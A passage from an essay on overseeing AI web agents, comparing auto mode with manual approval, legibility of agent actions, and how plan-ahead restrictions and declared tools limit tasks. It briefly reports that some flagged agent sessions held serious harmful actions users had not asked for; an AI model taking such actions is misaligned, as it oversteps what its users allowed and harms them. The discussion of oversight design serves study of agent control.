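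The figure may overstate the effect, because teams that adopt a new mode early may also be increasing their output for other reasons. The number of pull requests also does not measure their quality. Anthropic has some evidence that the extra output did not reduce safety. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harmful actions that users had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode.

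Either way, the 25% comes from interruptions, not from legibility. An agent can keep a clear record of everything it does without stopping to ask, and that record should save its overseer time. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people took less time to judge the helpful prover's solutions correctly as its training progressed. Reading one accurate sentence about a purchase takes less time than reconstructing the purchase from a dozen clicks.

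### Range of tasks

Restrictions limit an agent most clearly when they exclude a task altogether. Baya cannot carry out a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the steps depend on an email that it has not read when it writes its program. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends complete plans for highly structured sites with fixed rules, and step-by-step work for pages that change, depend on outside data or reveal only part of their state. A museum's booking form has features of both, because its steps stay the same while the available times change.

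In principle, legibility requirements need to exclude few tasks. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found that an agent could plan every task in WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, in advance if each site offered a complete and trusted set of operations. Current websites don't offer this. For example, one WebArena site, a discussion forum, has only 16 official operations, which are enough for a third of its tasks. Chow and colleagues added the missing operations by hand for each site that Baya used, and they have not yet automated that work.

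WebMCP may eventually fill many of these gaps, but nekuda's directory lists only 462 sites and demonstrations so far. Restrictions that don't depend on the site's cooperation can also interfere with tasks. INTACT's rule of considering one element at a time, for example, disrupted 3.7% of tasks on ordinary home pages. An agent that had to use declared tools could not buy tickets from a museum that declared none. If it only had to show the user an accurate description first, including the price and refund terms, it could still click "Confirm" on the museum's ordinary page.
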